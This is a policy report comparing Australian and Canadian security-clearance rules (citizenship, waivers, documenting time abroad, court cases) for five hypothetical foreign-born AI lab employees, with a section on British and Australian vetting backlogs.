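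In November 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) announced that TS-PA had replaced PV as the country's highest clearance. But existing holders keep PV and will probably move to TS-PA when their clearance comes up for review, and Defence did not expect these transfers to begin before 2026. Because PV is reviewed every seven years, some PV clearances could last into the early 2030s. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy amendment* also let some agencies keep issuing PV during the transition, and the framework's *Australian Government Personnel Security Adjudicative Standard 2026* (2026), which guides vetting officers' judgments, still covers it. Even so, someone who needs this level of access for the first time should now expect to deal with ASIO, while AGSVA still handles Baseline, NV1 and NV2.

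It is unclear whether the eligibility rules changed too. Flett said TS-PA would "achieve the same outcome" as PV, and ASIO is probably no laxer about citizenship than AGSVA is at Baseline. But we can't tell from that remark how many years of history ASIO requires, or whether it accepts waivers. The PV figures are the best available guide to TS-PA, but someone with an unusual background should ask the sponsor before relying on them.

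### The sponsor checks citizenship first

Federal, state and territory agencies can sponsor clearances, and an agency must sponsor the staff of its contractors. The exception is for members of the Defence Industry Security Program, a scheme for companies that do defence work. AGSVA says these members may be able to sponsor people up to NV2. A lab that joined could perhaps sponsor its own engineers for access to TOP SECRET material, but a government agency would have to sponsor them for PV or TS-PA.

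The sponsor must establish that the person is an Australian citizen before requesting the clearance. AGSVA's *Clearance Coordination Process*, internal instructions that Defence released in heavily redacted form under freedom of information law, tells staff to check each application for evidence of citizenship when it arrives. Because the citizenship law changed on 20 August 1986, anyone born in Australia on or after that date needs an Australian passport or proof of a parent's status as well as a birth certificate.

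The company or sponsoring agency will normally rule out a foreign researcher before AGSVA opens a case. People whom AGSVA turns down can ask for a review, but someone who was never put forward has no decision to challenge and will not appear in any count of refusals. Employers therefore have to ask staff about their citizenship and act on the answers, which is why some Australian defence firms have sought exemptions from discrimination law.

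Only AGSVA decides whether a person's background is checkable, and it does so during vetting. It then judges suitability by six traits: honesty, trustworthiness, maturity, tolerance, resilience and loyalty. AGSVA's *Agency governance* says the agency resolves any doubt "in the national interest", which in a close case presumably means against the applicant. Foreign ties count in this judgment, and applicants at every level must list their current and past citizenships, why they hold or gave them up, their regular contacts abroad and any foreign officials they know.

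### What makes time abroad checkable

AGSVA's published rules set no minimum period of residence in Australia. Vetting depends on whether other people and independent records can confirm the applicant's account, wherever the applicant was living.

AGSVA relies on referees for much of this checking. For NV1 and NV2, an applicant needs a supervisor who can cover at least three months and one or more personal referees who together cover all of the past ten years. Relatives, partners and former partners do not qualify. AGSVA prefers referees who are Australian citizens or permanent residents, then citizens of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or New Zealand, Australia's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It may accept others, but may then ask for additional referees.

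The preference concerns the referee's own nationality, which could cause problems for people from the AI industry. Five years in a Californian university department should be easy to verify, and an American doctoral supervisor would make an excellent referee. But if the applicant's closest friends there were students from India and China, they would be less preferred as referees, even though they knew the applicant in the same place over the same years.

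ADF Careers' *Checkable Background Pre-Screening* (2024) gives the most detailed public account of what counts as evidence. The armed forces use this form to avoid enlisting people who will later fail the background test. It asks for at least two referees for every part of the past ten years, which is more than AGSVA's own minimum. Where referees cannot cover the whole period, candidates can fill the gap with documents from government bodies, universities and private employers. For people from places where the state kept poor records or has collapsed, recruiters also consider records from aid agencies that register displaced people, and birth, marriage or death certificates from places of worship. Several credible documents for the same period are better than one. Recruiters do not pass this evidence on to AGSVA, so a candidate who satisfies them may not satisfy AGSVA, but the two are unlikely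 to differ much on what makes a good document.

AGSVA can accept substitutes for some missing documents. Its internal instructions allow people born in India who have no birth certificate to supply a passport, a high school certificate, a baptism certificate or an Overseas Citizenship of India document, with a sworn statement explaining the gap. Similar statements can replace some foreign marriage and divorce certificates. AGSVA accepts these statements only when the document is unavailable. If too much is missing, AGSVA may be unable to finish the assessment, and the application then fails even though no one has found fault with the applicant.

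Police records are harder to replace. According to the recruiters' form, the Australian Federal Police can help to obtain them within Australia, and the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade can help abroad, but foreign records are available only if the other country's government provides them. There is no public list of the countries that do, or of those whose records AGSVA trusts. The closest substitute is the list of preferred nationalities for referees, which suggests that a year in Toronto would count for more in an application than a year in Shanghai.

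### The eligibility waiver

A sponsor can ask to set aside the citizenship requirement, the checkable background requirement, or both. AGSVA's fact sheet *Sponsoring a Non-Australian Citizen's Security Clearance* (March 2025) gives the fullest description of the procedure. The government has since reissued the underlying policy, the Protective Security Policy Framework, most recently on 1 July 2026, according to the *PSPF Annual Release* page, so some details may have changed.

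The sponsor first identifies the person and the role, and creates a profile in AGSVA's online system. It then completes a waiver form (SVA013), in which it describes the job and the clearance required, explains why it prefers this candidate, and gives a risk assessment with an overall rating. The sponsor attaches immigration papers and evidence of the candidate's education and work.

The accountable authority of a Commonwealth entity, usually the head of a department or agency, must approve the waiver or delegate the decision to the entity's chief security officer. A private company has no accountable authority in this sense, so even a lab that can sponsor its own staff through the defence scheme would have to persuade Defence to waive the citizenship requirement for one of them. AGSVA checks that the form meets the requirements and, if it accepts the waiver, starts the ordinary vetting,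 which the applicant can still fail.

The policy reserves waivers for exceptional cases. AGSVA's *Employment screening* gives five examples of what might qualify:

- the foreign national is necessary to meet a critical objective;
- the sponsor cannot redesign the role to keep classified material out of it;
- no Australian citizen can do the job;
- the role creates no conflict of interest with the person's country of allegiance;
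- the person is a permanent resident who is actively seeking citizenship and should get it within a reasonable time.

AGSVA introduces these with "such as", so in theory any one of them might be enough, but together they look more like parts of a single argument. A sponsor that could show only that its candidate had applied for citizenship would struggle to explain to an official why the job could not wait or go to an Australian.

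For AI work, the third example is probably the hardest to satisfy. Australia has many machine-learning engineers, and showing that the best candidate is foreign doesn't show that no citizen can do the job. A lab would have a better case if the work depended on close knowledge of one model that only a few people had. But the government could reply that the lab should train an Australian colleague, or split the job so that the foreign expert does none of the classified work.

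A waiver covers one role and ends when the person leaves it. Moving to another role requires a review with a fresh risk assessment, which would be inconvenient for a company that reorganises its research teams every few months. The sponsor must also review every waiver annually to confirm that it is still needed and that its precautions still suit the risk.

Even with a waiver, people who are not Australian citizens cannot see material marked AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only). The agency that produced the material can decide, case by case, to reconsider the marking or prepare an edited version. Britain's UK EYES ONLY marking creates much the same obstacle.

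No waiver totals appear to be public. Government entities must report how many active waivers they hold and of which type, so the government should be able to produce a total. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether "exceptional" means a few dozen people or several thousand, and a lab has no basis for estimating its chances of getting a waiver.

### Foreigners with an allied clearance

If a foreign national holds a current clearance from a Five Eyes country, an Australian sponsor can ask AGSVA to recognise or transfer it. The sponsor names the issuing country and agency, and AGSVA asks them to confirm the clearance. This route spares the person a new investigation, but they may still need the waiver.

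AGSVA's guidance conflicts on whether a non-citizen with a recognised foreign clearance also needs a citizenship waiver. Its employment screening page describes the waiver as a fallback for foreigners without a recognised clearance, but its 2025 fact sheet requires an approved waiver before AGSVA will contact the other government. The fact sheet deals with this situation specifically, so a sponsor should plan on needing both the clearance and the waiver. The foreign clearance reduces the vetting work, but the sponsor must still make an exceptional business case for employing a non-citizen.

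Australia has a lighter arrangement for people who visit on Defence business. It can recognise their foreign clearances for up to 12 months if their country has a security of information agreement with Australia, which commits each side to protect the other's classified material. This suits an American engineer who flies in to install a system at a Defence site, but not obviously one who has settled in Melbourne.

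### How strict is the citizenship rule?

Australia requires citizenship even for access to PROTECTED material, while Britain will consider a foreigner for TOP SECRET, but a migrant to Australia can become a citizen fairly quickly. Under the general rule in the Australian Citizenship Act 2007, an adult can apply after four years of lawful residence, the last of them as a permanent resident, with limits on time spent outside the country. Years on a work visa count towards the four. The wait from application to ceremony varies, and several months to a year is a sensible allowance. The Act also has a shorter route, on narrow conditions, for some people whose work requires citizenship.

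A researcher who arrives in Sydney on a work visa in December 2026 and becomes a permanent resident within three years could apply for citizenship in December 2030 and, if all went well, be eligible for a clearance during 2031. AGSVA's rules would not then prevent the researcher from applying for NV2, which gives regular access to TOP SECRET material, if their earlier years abroad were checkable. For the same arrival date, Australia is slower than Britain at the SECRET level if the British sponsor is flexible, but it could be about five years faster at TOP SECRET.

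The citizenship rule affects people in their first four or five years in Australia, whether or not AGSVA could check their background. A permanent resident of five years has a complete Australian record for the whole period that Baseline covers. An officer could verify all of it, but AGSVA will not normally consider the case. If the same person becomes a citizen a year later, they can apply, even though their friends and overseas relatives have not changed.

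Naturalising is some evidence of commitment, since new citizens pledge loyalty to Australia and those from India or China must give up their original citizenship. But officials learn little from it about whether someone is open to pressure, because a new citizen's parent in Shanghai is just as exposed after the ceremony as before. A patient foreign intelligence service could also have its agent naturalise. Australia, like Britain, relies on the background check and the judgment of suitability to protect against such people. The citizenship rule mostly delays applicants, and it permanently bars those who cannot or will not naturalise.

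### Employees A to E under the Australian rules

The table applies these rules to the five imaginary employees, assuming a sponsor wants each of them cleared. "Can apply" means the person meets the citizenship test now. AGSVA would still have to find the applicant suitable and their background checkable. The last column uses the PV rules because they are the closest guide to TS-PA.

| Employee | Baseline | NV1 | PV or TS-PA |
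|---|---|---|---|
| A: Indian, 18 months in Australia | Not eligible; perhaps in three years | Not eligible; perhaps in three years | Not eligible; later depends on records from India |
| B: Chinese, permanent resident, seven years | Not eligible until naturalised | Not eligible until naturalised | Not eligible; later depends on records from China |
| C: Australian and Iranian, twelve years | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply, but years in Iran may be uncheckable |
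| D: Australian, back for one year | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply |
| E: American, three years, US Top Secret | Needs a waiver | Needs a waiver | Unclear before naturalisation |

Employee A is ineligible at every level without a waiver, and has a poor case for one because A holds a temporary visa and cannot yet be close to citizenship. A could apply to naturalise in two and a half years, if granted permanent residence in time. By then, the ten-year history for NV1 would consist almost entirely of A's time in Australia and the American doctorate, both of which AGSVA should be able to check. The citizenship rule therefore accounts for nearly all of the wait, rather than A's travels. PV would be harder, because A would need referees for school and university years in India.

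The contrast with Britain is sharpest for Employee B, who already meets all the usual residence figures for SC there but cannot get even a Baseline clearance in Australia. B has probably lived in Australia long enough to apply for citizenship and might be eligible for clearance within a year, but would have to give up a Chinese passport. Records should not be a problem for Baseline after that. For NV1, AGSVA would have to check two or three years before B's arrival, unless B waited until those years were no longer part of the period it checks. A waiver before B becomes a citizen seems unlikely. B could show a pending citizenship application, but the sponsor would also have to argue that a Chinese citizen's allegiance created no conflict with the role.

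Employee C meets the citizenship test and has spent the whole ten-year period for NV1 in Australia. As in Britain, officials would still have to judge C's ties to Iran, with ASIO involved from NV1 upwards. For PV, the history to be checked goes back to age 16, so if C came straight from Iran at 25, it includes nine years there. British officials normally look for ten years of residence, so they would not face that gap in the same form. Australia expelled Iran's ambassador and suspended operations at its Tehran embassy in August 2025, which cannot have made Iranian police records easier to obtain. C would need referees who knew him or her in Iran and, ideally, have since become Australian.

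Employee D does much better here than under a literal reading of the British residence figures, and can apply at all three levels now. D spent four of the five years that matter for Baseline, and six of the ten for NV1, in California, where American colleagues can act as referees and employers keep good records. The main risk is a lack of suitable referees, so D should find people who knew him or her throughout those years and check that some of them are American citizens.

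Employee E has already passed an investigation at least as thorough as the one for NV1, but still needs an exceptional business case to use the result. If E received a waiver, AGSVA could recognise the American clearance once the US government confirmed that it was current. E would still be barred from AUSTEO material. It is not public whether ASIO would accept an American Top Secret clearance towards TS-PA. If E becomes a permanent resident in time, E can apply for Australian citizenship in about a year, and can keep American citizenship because the United States permits dual nationality. Many sponsors would find it easier to wait for that than to make the case for a waiver.

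## Canada: Secret clearance for non-citizens and the 2025 citizenship rule for Top Secret

Canada requires citizenship only for its highest clearances. A foreign national can hold a Secret clearance if officials can verify ten years of the person's life, in Canada or elsewhere, but since January 2025 only citizens can obtain a new Top Secret clearance. An Indian researcher on a work visa can apply for Secret in Canada straight away, but is ineligible for any Australian clearance and would probably have to wait for SC in Britain. The researcher's main difficulty in Canada would be documenting the years spent abroad.

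### Reliability status, Secret and Top Secret

The rules come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Security Screening* (2025), which took effect on 6 January 2025 and replaced a 2014 standard. The Secretariat sets administrative policy for the whole federal government. Each level in the table includes the checks in the rows above it.

| Level | What it gives access to | Years of background | Checks it adds | Valid for |
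|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability status | Protected A and B | 5 | Identity, qualifications, references, credit history, criminal record | 10 years |
| Secret | Up to Secret | 10 | Assessment by CSIS, the intelligence service | 10 years |
| Top Secret | All classified levels | 10 | Internet search, wider police records, questionnaire or interview, foreign travel, passports, assets, military service, Canadian citizenship | 5 years |
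| Enhanced Top Secret | As above, for defence, security and intelligence work | 10 | Polygraph | 5 years |

"Protected" is Canada's label for sensitive information that falls outside the national interest, such as personal records.

To grant reliability status, which is not a clearance, officials judge whether someone is honest and trustworthy. For a clearance, they also judge the person's loyalty to Canada, with advice from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). Under the directive, they assess loyalty by conduct, looking for grounds to believe that the applicant has engaged in activities that threaten Canada's security, or might be induced to. Citizenship is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass this test. According to CSIS, its assessment is only one element of the department's decision.

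Reliability status and Secret clearance also have enhanced versions for people who handle law enforcement intelligence. These add an internet search, a wider check of police records and a questionnaire or interview, but they don't require citizenship. A permanent resident could therefore work with law enforcement intelligence classified Secret but be ineligible to read Top Secret documents.

Private companies deal mainly with the Contract Security Program at Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's purchasing department. According to the Government of Canada's *Security screening*, the programme handles screening for about 90 per cent of federal contracts with the private sector. Under the department's *Security clearance request process*, only a company security officer at a registered firm can submit a request. Since October 2021, the programme has screened people only for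 an active contract or lease, a bid that names them, work before a tender opens, or a multinational programme, according to the department's *Phase 1 of changes to the security screening process*. A lab could therefore have engineers screened before it wins a contract, provided it names them in the bid.

### Who can hold Top Secret

The directive reserves Top Secret and Enhanced Top Secret clearances for Canadian citizens, and applies the same rule to contractors. If officials cannot verify an applicant's citizenship after a reasonable effort, they cancel the process. A lab with a Top Secret contract would have to staff the classified part entirely with citizens. It would also have to find out which employees qualify without breaching discrimination law, which has caused trouble for a defence firm in Quebec.

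The citizenship rule does not apply to Secret clearance, and the government expects some applicants to be foreigners. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Residency and Travel Outside of Canada Questionnaire*, which covers all three main levels, includes a box for "landed immigrant", an older term for a permanent resident. The directive does not distinguish between permanent residents and people on work permits. However, the Contract Security Program may ask anyone born abroad for immigration documents, and a sponsor would be wise to check that it will accept a temporary resident before planning a project around one. Secret clearance does not give access to documents marked Canadian Eyes Only, which are closed to foreigners, as are their British and Australian equivalents.

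Non-citizens who already held Top Secret clearance when the directive took effect count as meeting the citizenship requirement while that clearance remains valid, until 6 January 2030 at the latest. Top Secret lasts five years, so a permanent resident who received it in March 2023 can keep it until March 2028 but must be a citizen to renew it. This transitional rule does not cover new applicants or people who move between Top Secret and Enhanced Top Secret, so promotion to a job that requires a polygraph could end the protection early. Defence Stories' *Is your security clearance up to date?* (2026), a notice to defence department staff, tells non-citizens that they can keep their clearance until it expires "but must become citizens".

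The directive gives no reason for the change. Canada's allies may have pressed for it, but this is a guess based on the directive's provision for polygraphs where Canada's information-sharing agreements require them.

The President of the Treasury Board, a cabinet minister, may grant temporary exceptions to the directive case by case if a department's most senior official requests one. In Australia, an agency head can make the equivalent decision. The Canadian directive gives no examples of what would justify an exception, so a lab should not plan on getting one.

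A department may give someone temporary access to sensitive material for up to four months when the work is necessary and nobody with the right screening can do it. The directive forbids departments to use temporary access in place of proper screening, and does not allow it for Enhanced Top Secret material or anything sensitive from another government.

### Documenting time abroad

Canada's published rules, like Australia's, set no minimum period of residence. Instead, applicants must account for every continuous stay of six months or more outside Canada during the last five years for Reliability status, or the last ten for Secret and Top Secret. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Out-of-country verifications* sets out the procedure for contractors' staff.

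The applicant first obtains a police certificate from each country, summarising any criminal record or confirming that there is none. The country's embassy or high commission in Canada must authenticate the certificate, and a certified translator must translate it if it is not in English or French. Anyone who lived in the United States must also send fingerprints to the FBI. The applicant gives the original documents to the company security officer, who submits them with the application. Applicants pay all the fees, and the government does not reimburse them, though an employer presumably could.

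Public Services and Procurement Canada's December 2024 *Out-of-country verification scenario* applies the procedure to an imaginary employee, John Smith. His company wants him to have Reliability status and a Secret clearance, and in the past ten years he has lived in the United States, Belgium and Saudi Arabia.

For his years in the United States, Smith must provide the police certificate, the FBI fingerprints and proof of what he did there, such as a job or a course. He studied in Belgium for a year, and the police certificate arrives in Flemish, so he has it translated and adds proof of his studies. He taught English in Saudi Arabia for eight months, but the Saudi authorities refuse to send him a certificate. His security officer forwards proof of the refusal to the Contract Security Program and asks which documents it would accept instead. Smith then has to obtain those, along with contact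 details that officials can use to check them. The programme will not start its assessment until it has everything, so the wait for these documents delays the whole application.

The scenario omits embassy authentication, which the main guidance requires for every certificate. This step may be the hardest for certificates from some countries. Canada expelled Iran's diplomats in 2012, for example, so Ottawa had no Iranian embassy to authenticate a certificate from Tehran.

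If an applicant cannot get a police certificate, the programme decides case by case whether to accept one or more of these:

- a letter from the foreign country's embassy in Canada;
- a letter from the Canadian embassy in that country;
- information from a security screening body in a partner country;
- a letter from a law enforcement agency, such as a local police force;
- a credit summary from a foreign financial institution;
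- a letter from a foreign university or school.

The programme also makes an exception for applicants who would put themselves at risk by contacting a foreign authority. They can explain why, and the programme then tells them what to supply instead of the certificate. This could help a Chinese or Iranian dissident whose request might alert the government they had fled.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive is more flexible than this guidance. It lists eight ways to account for time abroad, without ranking them. Six resemble the substitutes above, except that they include a police certificate. The seventh is work abroad for the Canadian government or armed forces, which is a reason to waive the documents under the contractor guidance. The eighth is any other source sufficient to account for the person's activities and the associated risk. Officials still have to weigh how adequate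 and reliable each source is.

That last category could matter a lot to someone who worked at a start-up in Shenzhen. The person might have tax records, an employment contract and a former manager now living in Vancouver, none of which the contractor guidance lists as substitutes. Under the directive, officials can consider all of them as evidence of what the person did in China. It is less clear that they can replace the police certificate, because the directive also requires one for the separate criminal records check. For that check, it allows alternatives only if the country does not issue certificates or if obtaining one would put the applicant at undue risk.

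The directive outranks the programme's narrower guidance, but a company security officer has to deal with the programme. An officer with a difficult case would do well to cite the directive's wording when asking to submit other evidence.

Applicants with short Canadian financial histories have a similar fallback. If a credit agency cannot produce a reliable report, officials must draw up a questionnaire about the applicant's finances instead, so a short history alone does not cause someone to fail the financial check.

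### When officials cannot verify enough

An applicant can follow all the guidance and still be refused because officials could not check the result. For Secret and above, CSIS must first establish whether it has enough information to make an assessment, and the directive lists insufficient information as a ground for denying a clearance. If CSIS has enough information and finds nothing adverse, that counts in the applicant's favour.

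Before refusing a clearance, officials must carry out what the directive calls a resolution of doubt. They give the applicant a summary of the missing, unverifiable or adverse information, as far as national security and privacy law allow, and hold an interview. Migrants therefore have a better chance to fill gaps than at the equivalent British level, SC, where officials interview applicants only exceptionally. Under the contractor guidance, the programme will deny the application if the applicant cannot supply sufficient documents, or if the programme or its security partners cannot validate the time abroad.

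Khaled Ibrahim's case, which the Federal Court (2021) decided under the old standard, shows how this can happen. Ibrahim, a former Egyptian diplomat who had worked on United Nations peacekeeping missions in several African countries, became a permanent resident of Canada in 2010. He received Reliability status in April 2017 for consulting work with the foreign ministry, and that July his firm requested a Secret clearance for him. He was not yet a citizen, but the reasons for what followed do not mention citizenship.

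Ibrahim supplied contact details for his employers and a police certificate from each country where he had lived or worked. Two years later, officials told him they had been unable to conduct meaningful checks in Sudan, the Central African Republic, Côte d'Ivoire and Egypt. After two interviews, and more than three years after the request, the procurement department closed his application for Secret and revoked his Reliability status. The main reason it gave was that he lacked ten years of history that could be verified. It also accused him of not being candid about his training and associations in Egypt, which he disputed.

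His lawyers argued that officials had made little effort to verify anything and had not called his references. Ibrahim argued that he could never get a clearance if it depended on checks with countries outside the Five Eyes. The court did not rule on either point. Ten days before the hearing, the government conceded that the process had been unfair, and the judge ordered a different official to decide again after Ibrahim had received a written statement of any adverse information and a chance to reply. The case establishes that officials must tell applicants about the gaps in time for them to respond. It does not settle whether a department can reasonably refuse someone solely because it cannot obtain another country's records.

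Ibrahim had police certificates, but officials still could not verify his time abroad to their satisfaction. This is the most worrying detail for lab staff, because a Chinese or Iranian police certificate might likewise meet the paperwork requirement without giving CSIS information it trusts.

Officials closed Ibrahim's application instead of refusing it. According to Eñano (2021), in *International consultant seeks judicial review of decision revoking his reliability status*, he called this a disguised refusal that deprived him of his right to complain to an independent body. The government replied that he had no such right, because the complaint process was only for people who had lost a job or a contract over a clearance. The court did not rule on his argument. In another case, the Federal Court explained that nobody can hold Secret or Top Secret clearance without meeting the requirements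 for Reliability status. Officials who revoke that status can therefore close the clearance request without deciding it.

That body is the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA). NSIRA's *security clearances* limits its role to clearances that a department head denied or revoked, and contracts denied solely because of a clearance decision. If the government's reading is right, a lab engineer who fails to get a clearance but returns to the lab's commercial work may have no grounds for a complaint to NSIRA. The engineer could still go to the Federal Court, as Ibrahim did, but the court will not decide who deserves a clearance.

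Closures also make it hard to interpret the Government of Canada's statement to applicants that "only a small fraction" are denied a status or clearance. The government gives no number and no breakdown by length of residence. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Personnel security screening decisions* lists incomplete background checks, unsigned forms and missed interviews among the reasons for closing a contractor's file. If the government leaves closed files out of its count, the fraction could be small even if many recent migrants never get a clearance.

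### Naturalisation

For foreign staff who want Top Secret clearance, the wait depends mostly on how soon they can become Canadian citizens. Under the Citizenship Act, an adult must be a permanent resident and have spent at least 1,095 days in Canada during the five years before applying. Each day in Canada as a temporary resident, such as on a work or study permit, counts as half a day, up to a credit of 365 days. Processing times vary, but a year from application to ceremony is a reasonable allowance.

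A researcher who arrives in Toronto on a work permit in December 2026 and becomes a permanent resident two years later could apply for citizenship in December 2030 and be eligible for Top Secret around the end of 2031. Someone who arrives as a permanent resident could be eligible about a year earlier. The Canadian timetable is close to the Australian one and roughly five years shorter than the usual British residence period for DV. While waiting for citizenship, the researcher could seek a Secret clearance in Canada, but would need a waiver for any clearance in Australia.

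### Employees A to E under the Canadian rules

The table applies only where a sponsor has a contract that justifies the request. As before, "can apply" means only that the person meets the formal conditions.

| Employee | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| A: Indian, 18 months in Canada | Can apply, with documents from the US and India | After citizenship, in perhaps three to four years |
| B: Chinese, permanent resident, seven years | Can apply, but three years in China may be unverifiable | After citizenship, in perhaps one year |
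| C: Canadian and Iranian, twelve years | Can apply | Can apply |
| D: Canadian, back for one year | Can apply, with documents from the US | Can apply, with the same documents |
| E: American, three years, US Top Secret | Can apply, usually without documents for time abroad | After citizenship, in perhaps one to three years |

Employee A does better in Canada than in the UK or Australia. The ten-year check for Secret covers A's 18 months in Canada, five years in the United States and about three and a half years before that, presumably in India. A needs police certificates from both foreign countries, FBI fingerprints and proof of the doctorate. The American checks should be straightforward, though the Indian ones are less predictable. Secret has no minimum residence requirement, so A doesn't have to wait to become eligible. By the time A can become a citizen, A will have spent nearly all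 of the previous ten years in Canada and the United States, so the application for Top Secret may involve less foreign paperwork than the one for Secret.

The formal rules allow Employee B to apply for Secret as a Chinese citizen, and B has lived in Canada long enough to cover the whole period for Reliability status. But the ten-year period for Secret includes three years in China. CSIS can hardly rely on the Chinese authorities to vouch for B's loyalty to Canada, and Ibrahim's experience suggests that a police certificate may not be enough. In three years, B's time in China will fall outside the ten-year period, but officials would still have to consider B's present ties. The border agency's questionnaire, for instance, asks about regular contacts abroad, foreign assets and anyone the applicant supports financially, which would include parents in China who receive money from the applicant.

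Officials could give B a clearance with conditions if they thought the conditions would contain the risk and the department could show that it needed B. But a person with such a clearance cannot see another government's classified information without that government's written consent, subject to any information-sharing agreement. On a project that uses American intelligence, B might therefore have the right clearance but be unable to read most of the material.

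If B already holds Reliability status for a less sensitive contract, a failed early request for Secret could also put that status at risk, as it did for Ibrahim.

Employee C is a citizen and has spent the whole ten-year period in Canada, so they are formally eligible for both clearances. The obstacle is the judgment of loyalty, and the closest precedent is the case of Irina Koulatchenko, which the Federal Court (2014) decided. She was a dual Canadian and Russian citizen who had come to Canada in 2000 and been accepted as a refugee. She worked for FINTRAC, the federal financial intelligence agency, with a Secret clearance, and needed Top Secret to keep the job. CSIS interviewed her and reported social contacts with three Russian diplomats, two of whom she had met through an ex-fiancé and at a circus show. It also reported that she seemed guarded and would "mostly likely say no" if someone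 approached her for information.

FINTRAC's director refused Koulatchenko Top Secret clearance, revoked her Secret clearance and Reliability status, and dismissed her. The court quashed the three screening decisions because FINTRAC had never told her of its concerns or let her respond, but it treated the dismissal as a contractual matter. C should expect similar questions about Iranian officials, and about military service, since Iran conscripts men. An employer should also consider whether Secret clearance would be enough before putting C forward for Top Secret, because the higher application brings closer scrutiny, which can lead to the loss of the lower clearance as well.

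Employee D can apply for both clearances now. D spent six of the last ten years in California, four of them within the last five, so even Reliability status requires the police certificate and the FBI fingerprints. The directive explicitly allows for time spent abroad, and the border agency's questionnaire exists to collect details of it, although its reference to verifying the last ten years of "residency in Canada" might alarm someone in D's position. Officials should have little trouble checking a Californian employer and an American bank. D's result therefore resembles the Australian one but involves more paperwork.

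Employee E can probably skip the FBI fingerprints, the certificate and the embassy visit. Public Services and Procurement Canada does not usually require documents for time abroad from someone with a valid clearance from a foreign government that has a bilateral security arrangement with the Contract Security Program. The guidance does not name the partners, but the United States is very probably among them. The Canadian Commercial Corporation's *How do I get security clearances for my employees?*, which advises exporters, describes a Canadian clearance as the same as one from the US Department of War. It does not state that Canada treats American clearances the same way, and E still needs a Canadian Secret clearance with its own CSIS assessment. E's employer should apply before the American clearance lapses, because the exemption requires a valid one.

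E's American clearance does not help E meet Canada's citizenship rule for Top Secret. If E has been a permanent resident for all three years in Canada, E could apply for citizenship now. If E has been on a work permit, those years count as only one year toward citizenship, and E must first become a permanent resident and then live in Canada for two more years. Until the citizenship ceremony, E can hold no more than Enhanced Secret clearance from Canada, even with a Top Secret clearance from the United States.

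## Vetting queues and their effect on hiring

People who meet the citizenship and residence rules must still wait to be vetted, and waits grew much longer in both Britain and Australia in the early 2020s. An employer with an eligible candidate will usually have more trouble with this delay than with refusals, which are rare. According to the Australian National Audit Office, AGSVA decided 452,369 cases between June 2016 and May 2024 and denied 165 of them, or 0.04 per cent. The count leaves out cancelled applications and people whom no employer put forward.

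### The British backlog

UKSV's two main targets were to finish 85 per cent of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85 per cent of DV cases within 95 days. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that UKSV had missed both targets every month since August 2021.

| Measure | Target | Earlier in 2022 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC and SC finished within 25 days | 85% | 15% (September) | 36% |
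| DV finished within 95 days | 85% | 7% (April) | 54% |
| Average time for a new DV | 95 days | 177 days (April) | 98 days |
| Average time for a DV renewal | 200 days | 190 days (April) | 255 days |

In 2019–20, UKSV finished more than 86 per cent of new DV cases within 95 days, and fewer than 4 per cent took longer than 180. From April to November 2022, it finished 34 per cent within 95 days, and 30 per cent took more than 180. UKSV's DV caseload peaked at 14,600 in June 2022, about 9,900 more than it would have been if UKSV had been meeting its target.

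Demand for clearances rose after the pandemic, by 57 per cent for DV and 60 per cent for CTC and SC in 2021–22. Departments forecast their needs each October for the following financial year, but in 11 of the 12 months of 2021–22 they asked for more clearances than they had forecast. UKSV had 669 staff in April 2021 and estimated that it needed 985. Its computer system dated from 2014 and often failed, and the project to replace it had collapsed after running £9 million over its £19 million budget.

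The government postponed DV renewals in 2018, 2019 and 2020 to save time, but this made the backlog worse because the postponed cases came due together in 2021–22. UKSV did not then record how many of its cases were renewals, so it could not tell how large the increase would be. In July 2022 it began postponing renewals again, by 12 months, except for high-risk cases. The backlog fell by 2,900 cases between June and November, but 1,200 of these were postponed renewals that UKSV will eventually have to process.

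Renewals are meant to catch changes in a person's life, such as new debts or a new partner, so postponing them carries a security risk. The lighter checks that might have compensated for the delays were not working well either. DV holders and their managers should complete an appraisal form every year, but the National Audit Office counted only about 49 per cent of the expected forms over two years. UKSV had also missed its target for scheduled aftercare (interim reviews of DV holders) every month since April 2018.

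There is less evidence about the effect on departments' work. The auditors did not try to measure it, though they noted that 33 of the 62 letters ministers sent or forwarded about vetting over two years concerned delays. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Alex Chisholm, the civil service's chief operating officer, accepted that the Cabinet Office had never fully assessed it. Dunton's *MPs doubt Cabinet Office’s ability to fix security-vetting failings* (2023) reports that the committee had "little faith" in the latest reform plans and concluded that departments might be unable to progress their work. Verdict, a technology news site, cites an estimate that the delays caused inefficiencies worth £17 million a year. If that is roughly right, the delays cost about two-fifths as much as the £43 million a year that UKSV spent on its regular service.

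### The recovery and the missing figures

Chisholm told the committee that UKSV had completed about 800 DV cases in December 2021 and over 2,000 in December 2022, with around 20 per cent more resources. Single months can exaggerate a trend, but the National Audit Office also found a rise, though a smaller one of 49 per cent, when it compared April to November in the two years. The Cabinet Office later said that average times for the highest clearance had more than halved in the year to April 2023.

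The minister Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, told Parliament that UKSV had completed its recovery programme on 1 April 2024 and was consistently meeting its targets. He has not published the figures behind this claim. When an MP asked what proportion of DV cases had met the 95-day limit in each of the past six months, Jarvis (2025), in *Government Departments*, replied only that UKSV continued to meet its targets. Jarvis (2025), in *Vetting*, gave much the same answer to a request for average times at each vetting level.

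It is unclear which targets he meant, because UKSV reviews them regularly with its customers. The 95-day figure was still current in May 2024, according to ONR's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024), the nuclear safety regulator's reply to an information request. If it still applies, UKSV could meet the target every month while leaving 15 per cent of DV cases open indefinitely, or nearly 2,700 people a year on the average intake of 17,900 requests.

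Some applicants face a second wait after UK Security Vetting has finished. The Office for Nuclear Regulation makes its own decisions on Developed Vetting (DV), aiming to do so within a further 95 days, so a nuclear worker could wait more than six months even if both bodies meet their targets. The Institute for Government warns that DV can take over six months, though it notes that performance has improved.

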